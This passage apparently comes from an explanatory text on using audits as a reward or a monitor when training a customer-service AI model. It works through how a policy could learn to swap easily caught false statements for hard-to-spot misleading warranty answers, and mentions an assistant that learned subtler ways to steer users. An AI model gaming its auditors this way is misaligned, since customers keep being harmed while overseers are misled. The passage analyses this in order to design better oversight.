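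The redesign also helped only people who had noticed a problem and found the website. They may resemble people who reply to postal surveys only after a reminder. Houseman describes research that found late replies were an unreliable guide to the views of people who never replied. Likewise, customers who complain once it becomes easy may have little in common with those who still don't.

### Audits as a monitor or as a reward

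A company can make audit results part of the reward, as in the calculations above, or keep them out of training and use them only to monitor the assistant. Including them in the reward directly reduces the gain from harming silent users. But the policy is then rewarded for satisfying auditors, which isn't always the same as treating customers properly.

Suppose auditors check 20% of conversations, with a penalty of 5 points for each harm they find. They catch 90% of false statements about charges but only 10% of misleading answers about warranties. For each false statement to a silent user, the policy then loses an average of 0.9 points from audits and 0.25 from complaints, more than the 1 point it gains. For a misleading warranty answer, it loses only 0.35. If the policy stopped making false statements about charges and gave misleading warranty answers just as often instead, auditors would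 find 10 of every 100 harms they checked, down from 90. The company would see a large improvement, although the assistant would be harming as many people as before. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations and the assistant learned subtler ways to steer its users.

Monitoring avoids this problem because training doesn't reward the policy for getting past the auditors. The results should remain a fair measure of the harms that auditors can recognise. But monitoring doesn't change the incentive by itself, so someone has to act on the results, for example by removing the deduction for refunds.

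A company can use audits both to train the policy and to check it, if it keeps the two sets of audits apart. Out of 1,000 audits a week, it might use 900 in the reward and give the other 100 to different staff, with more time and access to all the records. If the harm rate fell from 10% to 2% in the first set but stayed at 10% in the second, the policy would probably have learned to satisfy the first group of auditors. A sample of 100 is large enough to reveal a gap of that size, but not a difference of one or two percentage points.

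Some facts are harder for a policy to manipulate than an auditor's opinion. A program can check after every conversation, instead of only a sample, whether the shop returned the second payment for the lamp, and the assistant's wording can't change the result. Such checks work for double charges and failed cancellations, but not for misleading advice, where someone still has to judge what the assistant wrote.

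Audits can act somewhat like a reward even when their results are not used in training. If a company trains ten versions of its assistant and releases the one with the best audit results, it may be choosing the version whose harms are hardest to spot. This pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training steps, but it grows with each version the company rejects based on an audit.
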